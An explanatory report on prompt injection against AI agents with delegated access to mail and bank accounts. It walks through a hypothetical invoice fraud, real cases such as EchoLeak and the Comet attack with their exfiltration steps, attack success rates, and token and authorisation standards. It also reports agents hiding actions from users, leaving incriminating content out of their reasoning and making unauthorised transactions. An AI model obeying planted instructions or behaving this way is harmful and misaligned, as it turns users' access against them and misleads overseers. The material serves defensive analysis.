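# Prompt injection and responsibility for the permissions users give AI assistants

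## Assistants that use a person's accounts, and the parties involved

An AI agent is an assistant, usually built on a large language model, that both answers questions and takes actions through other software. People now let agents read their mail, sort their files and pay their bills. The agents work inside the user's own accounts, with rights that come from the user. This arrangement is called delegated access.

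Text from outside can redirect an assistant that has access to a person's accounts, because its language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page, email or invoice as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. When an attack succeeds, the bank or mail service receives a valid request from an assistant the account holder connected, but for something the account holder never wanted. Who should be held responsible depends on what the permission covered, who set its limits and who could have stopped the action.

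### From a request to an action in an account

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal "on behalf of a user" and uses outside tools to reach it. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, focuses instead on autonomy, describing systems that plan and carry out tasks "without constant human input". For permissions, the tools and the words "on behalf of" matter more than autonomy, because an assistant that needs frequent human help can still spend its user's money.

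A language model by itself only produces text. To turn the text into action, developers connect the model to a program called a harness, which records the conversation, stores memory between sessions and runs tools. A tool is a function for a task such as searching a mailbox or submitting a payment.

Suppose a user types "find the plumber's invoice and pay it". The harness passes this request to the model with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured line that names the mail-search tool and gives "plumber invoice" as the search term. The harness sends the search to the mail service with a credential for the user's account, and adds whatever comes back to the text the model reads next. Once that text includes the invoice, the model outputs another call, to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. The cycle repeats until the model produces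 an ordinary reply.

Every model action, even a bank payment, passes through the harness, which is why the Forum regards the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. But the model takes the account number in the payment call from what it has read, including the invoice.

The harness also needs a credential that the mail service or bank will accept. Users often supply one by linking the account. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a preview of financial account linking in ChatGPT for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The user picks "Finances" in the ChatGPT sidebar or types a request to connect accounts, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT now lets Pro users connect bank and investment accounts* (2026), and Plaid, a company that links apps to financial accounts, supplies connections to more than 12,000 institutions. Quartz (2026) reported that at launch ChatGPT could analyse balances,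 transactions and debts but could not move money. Reading and acting are separate permissions. Mail services similarly distinguish permission to read messages from permission to send them.

Browsing agents instead operate web pages much as a person does, by clicking and typing. If the user has already logged in to a shop or bank in that browser, the agent can do whatever the open session allows. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

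### How many people give assistants this access

Few people in Britain had given an AI assistant access to their finances by spring 2026. In April 2026, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts for *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. Sixteen per cent used AI for at least one personal finance task, mostly to summarise information or suggest what to do. Of those users, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, or about 2% of everyone surveyed. Some of that access will be read-only, so the share who let an assistant move money is presumably lower.

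EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports a much higher figure. The consultancy surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, and 11% said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. The choice of countries may explain part of the gap, since use of autonomous AI ranged from 11% in the most hesitant group of markets to 24% in the keenest. EY also used a broad category that included self-driving taxis, and some respondents may have been thinking of older kinds of automatic banking.

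Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 American adults in March 2026. Among those who had used an AI service in the past week, only 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, while 27% had used AI inside another app, such as Gemini in Gmail.

Considerably more people are willing to use AI agents than already use them. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's research, reports that 13% of the FCA's respondents would give an AI real-time access to their banking data, and that around a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals set in advance. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026) predicts that consumers "will soon gain agents that act on their behalf". Agents have improved considerably since the spring, so the survey figures are probably low by now.

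### Prompt injection and the invoice example

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that an AI model treats as an instruction, although its user never gave it. The text may sit in a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of a tool, and it works because models have no dependable way of separating instructions from other material. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender, with hidden text that directs a mail agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. (The Forum also applies the term to a "direct" form, in which users themselves type text meant to override a system's guardrails. Nobody is then turning the user's permission against the user.)

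Arzu Abbasova describes a prompt injection attack involving payments in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. A very small business uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails the business an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details. The agent follows them and sends the fraudster the money.

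The owner earlier gave the agent authority over a whole class of payments, but did not approve this payment or click a malicious link. Such an advance decision is a standing rule. The alternative would have been an approval prompt, a request during the work for the owner to allow or refuse one particular action.

Abbasova's case is hypothetical, but its details are ordinary. A bank employee reviewing the payment might see a modest sum, requested by the agent that the owner had connected. Only the account number would be new, and that might not seem suspicious because businesses sometimes change banks.

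The same sum could leave the same account for different reasons. If the user tells the agent to pay a sham invoice to cheat a business partner, the user is misusing the agent, which has done exactly what the user wanted. If the agent reads £90 as £900 on a genuine invoice, it has made a mistake that no attacker caused. The Forum distinguishes such errors from attacks, describing them as cases in which an agent tries to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend.

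The invoice example also differs from password theft. A thief who has the owner's banking password can log in and make the transfer directly, and the owner can shut the thief out by changing the password. In the invoice example, the fraudster never holds a credential. The agent's access is genuine throughout, and changing the password would not remove the hidden text.

"Overreach" is a broader term for any action by an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it. It covers both a payment the agent makes because it misread an invoice and one it makes because an attacker hid instructions in the invoice. The two may look alike on a bank statement, and an investigator might need the original invoice and the agent's logs to tell them apart.

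The boundary between prompt injection and ordinary deception is less clear. According to RUSI's commentary, fraudsters put up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after the brand lost its standalone site in 2026, and the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. A copycat site that looks genuine can mislead an assistant without any hidden commands. A forged invoice with a visible but false account number could likewise fool an agent or a tired bookkeeper. The shoppers still had to decide whether to buy, whereas the owner of the small business had delegated that decision.

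### The five parties

Up to five parties have a hand in a case like this, and each controls something different.

| Party | In the invoice example | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The owner of the business | Which accounts to connect, what to ask for, how much to permit |
| Provider | The company that builds or operates the agent | The model and harness, the available tools, the points at which the agent stops for approval |
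| Deployer | Nobody, if the owner subscribes directly; possibly an accountancy firm that offers the agent to its clients | The settings for staff or customers, the data within the agent's reach, the logs |
| Connected service | The mailbox and the bank | Whether to accept the agent, which requests to carry out, what further checks to make |
| Attacker | The fraudster | The wording of the invoice and where to send it |

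Users have only coarse control over the damage a prompt injection can do. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage from a failure grows with the trust and permissions a user has granted, so a user who connects fewer accounts or sets lower limits has less to lose. But users cannot retrain the model, and they are unlikely to notice hidden text in an invoice that only the assistant opens.

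Providers are in nearly the reverse position. They can strengthen the model's resistance to planted instructions for every customer at once, yet they do not know which bank details belong to this owner's plumber unless the owner or the accounting records supply them. (The Forum lists model developers separately from the firms that supply tools and harnesses. Sometimes these are different companies, and then the provider's share of control is itself split.)

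A deployer, if there is one, can use well-established security measures such as running the agent in a closed environment, giving it only the access a task requires, watching for unusual behaviour and keeping records for later investigation. The connected service carries out the final step, so a bank, for example, can refuse a transfer the agent requests. But the bank usually receives only the request, without the conversation that led to it. The Forum suggests only that merchants and host sites "may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority".

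The attacker controls the least of anyone, a few lines of text, and still picks where the money goes.

The Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility. That seems right as a description of who can do what, but the Forum is an association of developers, who have an interest in not carrying the responsibility alone. An agreement to share the work of prevention also would not settle how to divide any losses.

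### Four senses of owning a permission

Owning a permission can mean granting it, setting its limits, being able to withdraw it, or answering for what an agent does with it. Different people can have these roles.

An employee of a small law firm might connect an assistant to her work mailbox. She grants the permission when she clicks "allow", but the firm's IT administrator has already decided that the assistant may read and send mail and may not open the shared client files. Either of them can disconnect the assistant at any time, and the mail service can disconnect it for all its customers if a security fault comes to light. If the assistant forwards a client's confidential letter to a stranger, the client will complain to the firm, whose partners did not grant the permission and may not have known that the assistant was there.

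Withdrawing a permission protects a user only from later harm. An owner who disconnects the agent after a fraudulent transfer prevents the next one but does not recover the money already sent.

Of the four, users seem to understand answering for the result least. The FCA asked its respondents what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Only 40% knew that no formal route to redress existed. Among people who already used AI for personal finance, 41% picked at least one protection they did not have, compared with 21% of all respondents. The question was about advice, not payments, where the rules differ, but the answers suggest that many people hand over access with a mistaken idea of who would answer for the result.

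In the invoice example, the owner granted the permission, accepted a limit of £1,000 and could presumably have withdrawn the agent's authority at any time before the payment. It is much less clear whether the owner must also answer for the transfer, partly because it is unclear whether the owner consented to it. RUSI's commentary distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to select recipients, and an owner who sets up an agent may never have specified which was meant. The owner could have prevented the payment by asking to approve any new bank details, but the provider could perhaps have built an agent that ignored the hidden text, and the bank could have queried an unfamiliar account. If nobody can recover the money from the fraudster, it is also unclear which of the three should pay.

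## How hidden text turns an assistant's access against its user

An attacker who uses prompt injection needs no password and no contact with the user. The attacker only has to put text where the user's agent will read it and wait for the user to make an ordinary request.

### From planted text to a valid request

Before the user does anything, an attacker writes instructions into a web page, a shared document or an email, often in a form people will not notice, such as white text on a white background. The instructions have no effect until an agent opens the page, document or email.

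Later the user makes a harmless request, perhaps for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness fetches the messages and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model processes to produce its next output. The context now contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the genuine messages and the planted one.

A language model converts all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token should come next. Developers mark off the user's words from the output of tools and train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in retrieved text. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples, so nothing inside the model guarantees that it won't act on a sentence in an email. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems,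 that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as material to assess.

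An agent can turn the hidden instruction into a tool call, which the harness sends with the user's credential like any other call. The mail service then checks that the credential is genuine and that its scope (the actions it allows) includes sending mail. Both checks pass because the user did connect this agent and allow it to send mail. The request usually has no field that explains why the agent is making it.

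The agent may then finish the user's task, so the summary arrives as expected. Planted text can also include an instruction to leave the extra action out of the reply. A user who judges the agent by its replies would see nothing wrong.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used. Tymshare's engineers let it save them by giving it permission to write to any file in its own directory.

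The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

The compiler had the right to change that file, although the customer did not. Hardy finds no easy answer to who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. Forbidding output files in the compiler's directory would have blocked some legitimate requests, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler was a deputy with authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and that it had no way to indicate which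 authority to use for a particular file.

His remedy was a different kind of permission, called a capability, which identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not send the debugging output there just by naming the file.

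An agent that reads mail is a deputy in much the same sense, because it uses one person's authority while handling text that somebody else supplied. Hardy's remedy, capabilities, suits the agent less well. It would have worked in the compiler because a programmer had fixed in advance which step used which file. In an agent, the model picks the tool and fills in the values after it has read the stranger's text. Even if the user has properly given the agent a capability to make payments, planted text can lead the model to make the wrong one.

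The attacker also has far more freedom than Tymshare's customer, who could choose only the name of a file. The writer of a malicious email can propose an entire task in any words, and try other words if those fail. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". Capabilities still help, though less, because a model cannot misuse one it never received.

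In Hardy's story, it is also hard to assign blame by looking for a mistake. The engineers granted the licence for a sensible purpose unrelated to the harm. A user is in a similar position if they let an agent send mail so that it can answer invitations, and it forwards a confidential letter.

### Why some combinations of access are dangerous

What an attacker can gain depends on the agent's combination of permissions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

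Hidden text can make an assistant leak private data only if the assistant has access to that data, reads text written by strangers, and can send information out. An agent that reads a private inbox but cannot send anything out may produce a misleading summary, but it cannot leak the messages. If it can send messages but reads only documents that the user wrote, an attacker has nowhere to put hidden instructions. An agent that browses the open web without any private data has little worth stealing.

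An ordinary mail assistant has all three as soon as the user connects it, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply. The Forum suggests allowing only mail from trusted senders, or only replies to approved recipients. It concedes that such limits make an agent less useful, and an assistant that cannot read a new customer's first message would serve many businesses poorly.

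An agent that can open web addresses can leak a password without sending an email, by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the password written into the address. According to the Forum, some developers therefore stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

Memory can also bring the three together over time. If an agent saves planted text in its memory, the text can reappear in a later task, even if the original page is gone. An agent might read a malicious page on Monday, when it has no access to anything private, and follow the page's instructions on Thursday, after the user has connected a mailbox.

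The trifecta describes theft of information, however, and a fraudulent payment requires fewer conditions. In the invoice example, the fraudster needed only an agent that would read the invoice and could move money. Removing the agent's access to private data, as a provider might do, would leave the business just as exposed to this fraud, because the fraudster did not have to learn any secret.

### Documented cases

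In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the attack works even if the employee never opens it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search can bring the email into the model's context, and the model writes internal data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. This was prompt injection in the strict sense, and all three parts of the trifecta were present. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

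Two months later the browser maker Brave published details of an attack on Comet, a competing browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail session and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account.

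This too was prompt injection, and the researchers demonstrated it without harming a real user. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave said after publication that they were incomplete. Brave is a competitor, but the attack shows what an agent can do in a browser where its user is already logged in.

People lost control of their Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026, though probably not because of prompt injection. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March that its AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance. On 31 May, instructions for abusing the assistant began to spread on the messaging service Telegram.

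Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker, whose internet connection seemed to come from near the target's home town, requested a password reset and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. Attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They said the method failed against any account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

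The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the assistant "functioned as intended", but because of a bug in separate code, the system never compared the email address a person supplied with the one on the account. Meta disabled the tool the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of potentially affected accounts to confirm their identity. It promised to fix the missing check before relaunching the tool.

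If Meta's account is right, this was nearly the same problem Hardy described. The support tool had the company's authority to reset passwords, a stranger supplied an address, and nothing in the system checked whether the stranger was entitled to use it. The attackers typed their requests into the chat themselves, so no outside content redirected a user's own agent.

Speaking to Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, instead compared support bots to human support staff, whom callers can trick. Meta has an obvious reason to prefer blaming a conventional bug over an assistant that was tricked, but a missing check would explain why a plain request was enough. Under either explanation, Meta had decided what the assistant could do to people's accounts, and the account holders had not granted it any permissions.

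### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish the share of test attacks that succeed. Many figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in the year. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

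Anthropic's models do better still on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so the gap between 8.5% and 2.0% is only a rough guide to which model is safer.

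The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

OpenAI found in its own automated tests that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. With the remaining 0.21% succeeding, the formula puts the chance of at least one success at about 3% after 15 attempts, 19% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. An attacker would have an even chance after about 330 attempts, and a program can send 330 emails in a few minutes.

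Real attempts are not independent, and results for an older model show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. The last column of the table shows the formula's estimates, based on the rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Calculated from 4.7% per attempt |
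|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few attempts, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. The formula treats every scenario as average, so it tends to overstate the risk when an attacker repeats similar attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

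Even so, attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reported, from an Anthropic system card of February 2026, that attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1%.

An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. At a success rate of 0.21%, sending one message to each of 1,000 users' agents would produce about two successes on average, and a fraudster may not care which users are affected. If the messages are identical and the agents run on the same model, most wordings will probably fail on nearly all the agents, while an occasional one works on many.

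These figures don't measure how often people are attacked in ordinary use. Testers pick strong attacks, which raises the rates. A fixed set of old attacks, however, can make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that a model with a fairly good score on one test can do badly on another in a different setting. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where it had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is a poor guide to everyday browsing.

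### Whether the weakness can be removed

The NCSC article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A website might ask for a customer's name and paste the answer into a database command. An attacker who types part of a command instead of a name can read or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's answer separately, so the database never treats the answer as a command.

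David C argues that nothing equivalent exists inside a language model, where there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, mark outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't create a boundary, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved.

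The results for Opus 5 came later, and The Decoder's headline suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The sample is also not random, because attackers look for wording that the testers missed. A parameterised query, by contrast, stops even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

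David C seems to be right about models as developers now build them. His argument does not depend on how often attacks succeed, so lower success rates do not refute it. They do make the remaining risk more tolerable, and it may already be low enough for a task such as summarising news articles. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk to manage, to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Forum similarly advises against relying on detection alone. Both recommend limits that work outside the model and hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

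David C also expects a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if companies add language models to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. Programmers knew of SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected. There still seem to be few documented prompt injection attacks with real victims, but not many people let agents move their money.

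### What the logs record

After a loss, someone has to work out whether an attacker manipulated the agent. The bank statement may not show this, and a harness log that records only tool calls adds little, since it repeats the same amount and account number.

A fuller log would help an investigator find the hidden text. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Failed tool calls might even reveal an attacker who is still refining the wording. But such a log also contains the user's private mail, and it usually belongs to the provider or the deployer, who may be arguing that they should not have to pay.

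Finding hidden text in the log still would not prove that it caused the payment, because agents sometimes do the wrong thing without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. Even with its default policy on when to ask for confirmation, the model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%.

The model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. An investigator could run the task again without the hidden text, but a model's output can vary between runs, so the comparison might need many runs and would yield only a probability.

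The uncertainty can also help a dishonest user. A business owner who told an agent to pay a supplier and later regretted it could claim that something in the invoice had redirected the agent. If the provider kept only the tool calls, its records might look the same as they would if the claim were true.

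## How a user's consent is recorded in tokens, scopes and signed mandates

When a small business owner connects an agent to the business's bank account, the bank records what the owner agreed to. The bank can later check a payment only against that record. Most such records are OAuth tokens, which specify the types of action the agent may take. A newer kind, the signed mandate, can also name a payee and an amount.

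### From a shared password to an access token

The crudest way to let a program into an account is to give it the password. An early Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft of the OAuth standard lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can do anything the account holder can, with no time limit. To shut out one program, the account holder has to change the password, which shuts out all the others too.

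OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that a service issues to one program. In an example from a later IETF draft, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service gets a token for the photos and never learns her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out the finished version, which is still the usual way to link online accounts.

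For the business owner, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's software opens the bank's authorisation page in the owner's browser. The request identifies the agent and lists the scopes it wants, such as `accounts.read payments.create`.
2. The owner logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never handles the password.
3. The bank shows a consent screen with the agent's name and a plain description of each scope, such as "view your balances" and "make payments".
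4. If the owner clicks "allow", the bank sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
5. The software exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

Access tokens often expire within an hour, so the bank may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens without asking the owner again. One approval can therefore give the agent access for months.

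The owner can withdraw the permission by disconnecting the agent in the bank's settings. The bank then rejects the agent's refresh token, but other programs keep their tokens. An access token that the agent already holds may work for a little longer, because some services check only its signature and expiry time.

For the invoice agent, the bank's record would contain the identities of the owner and the agent, the two scopes and an expiry time, but nothing about the plumber, the invoice or the sum.

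### What a scope leaves out

A scope specifies a type of action but not what a particular action is for. For example, `payments.create` covers paying a plumber's bill, paying it twice and paying a fraudster.

This mattered less for the printing service, which does only one thing with photos. An agent can use the same scope for a different task every day, so the scope gives the connected service much less information about what the user wants.

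In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the token from that approval still permits checkout. The shop receives the valid token but not the instruction, which never leaves the agent's provider, so it completes the sale.

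A service could ask for consent in more detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define an extension that replaces or supplements scopes with structured fields. A draft of it from the IETF (2022) includes a request to transfer €123.50 to a named merchant at a particular account number. A similar request for the plumber's invoice might contain:

```
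{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "640.00" },
  "creditorName": "Hill Plumbing",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "GB00PLUM00000000000001" }
}
```

The bank can show these details to the owner and refuse any payment that differs from them. But the agent's software writes the request, so if the agent has already read the fraudulent invoice, the request may contain the fraudster's account number, and the owner would have to notice that it was wrong. If the owner approves the plumber's real account number in advance, the bank can reject the fraudster's number by itself.

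Even detailed fields only approximate a user's purpose. The owner wants to pay for a repair that the plumber has finished, but the bank can check an account number and not whether the repair is finished.

### Impersonation and delegation

A token can present the agent to the bank in two ways. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits a different service. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service cannot distinguish the program from the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program acting for them.

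A delegation token for the invoice agent could contain these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "owner@smallbusiness.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent.example" },
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, the user whose rights the agent is using, and `act` is the actor, the agent. `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, noon on 5 December 2026). Without the `act` line, the agent would be impersonating the user. To get a token that names both, a program submits one token for the user and another for itself.

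With delegation, the bank's log shows that an agent requested the payment for the owner. An investigator could then rule out that the owner mistyped the account number. But the extra log entry would not have stopped the fraud, because the request did come from the agent the owner had connected.

Delegation tokens can also record a chain of actors. If the owner's assistant passes the job to a specialised payment agent, the token can list the payment agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the list serves mainly as a history of the delegation.

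Chains of tokens make consent harder to withdraw. The standard does not closely link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the first does not necessarily cancel the second. Short lifetimes reduce the problem, and one example token in the standard lasts a minute.

An agent that works in a browser where the user has already logged in usually, in effect, impersonates the user without any token exchange. A bank, for example, receives the same session data as it would if the user were clicking.

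### How the Model Context Protocol handles authorisation

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a revision dated 28 July, applies a draft of OAuth 2.1, an update to OAuth 2.0. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the agent should take their credentials from that computer instead of using OAuth.

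Suppose the bank offers its functions through an MCP server. The agent first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of the bank's authorisation details and, usually, the scopes the request needs. The agent's software opens a browser, the owner sees a consent screen, and the rest follows the ordinary OAuth process.

MCP also limits each token to one server. The agent's software must state which server a token is for, and every server must reject tokens meant for another. If the owner also connects a malicious calendar tool, the tool's operator cannot use the token it receives at the bank.

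An agent can ask for more access as it works. If its token lacks a necessary scope, the server should name the missing scope, and the agent's software should then request a new token that combines it with the earlier ones. An owner who let the agent read invoices on Monday might therefore see a request for payment access on Thursday, when a bill is due. The owner then decides about payment access closer to when the agent would use it. But permissions build up, and text hidden in the bill could have prompted the request. The owner might see the same consent screen whether the request came from that text or from the task itself.

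The July revision of MCP did not change these basics. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements, including stricter checks on which authorisation server sent a response and guidance on refresh tokens for long tasks, but finds no fundamentally new concepts. MCP therefore still has OAuth's weakness, because a valid token with the right scope gives the server no information about the task.

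### Proposals for agent identity

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller record in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They would add agent-specific credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a widely used login system built on OAuth. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent and its properties, and a delegation token would link the two and set out what the agent may do. They also suggested translating plain-language instructions into access rules that people can inspect. For example, "Pay our usual suppliers, up to £1,000" might become a list of suppliers and a spending limit, though someone would still have to check that the list is right.

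In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper says existing standards are adequate for simple cases inside one organisation but have gaps where agents work across organisations or pass work to other agents. It favours explicit delegation over impersonation.

Most of the 2026 work is at an early stage. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the `act` field already exists, but that the standards define no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token or to indicate what kind of actor it names. The document is one person's proposal to the IETF, and its first version was set to expire on 1 November.

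In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority and link that authority to a person. According to Stuff, the proposed work begins with agents inside organisations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may address public-facing and individual agents later. The initial work probably wouldn't cover a small business's agent that moves between a mailbox and a bank.

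Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in July, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. It would also generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records connecting the user's instruction to the final outcome across different companies.

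| Specification or proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange, rich authorization requests | Published IETF standards, at the "Proposed Standard" level |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft |
| MCP authorisation | Published specification, optional for developers |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual draft, not adopted as a standard |
| NIST concept paper | Draft, with public comments under review |
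| South and colleagues' credentials | Research proposal |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill before the US Senate |

Companies routinely build on standards labeled "Proposed Standard", such as OAuth 2.0, which has had that label since 2012. No standard requires a bank to accept tokens that identify an agent.

### Who signs a payment mandate

Payment companies need more detail than a scope provides. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open way to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Its central record is the mandate, a signed digital document that anyone with the right key can check for changes.

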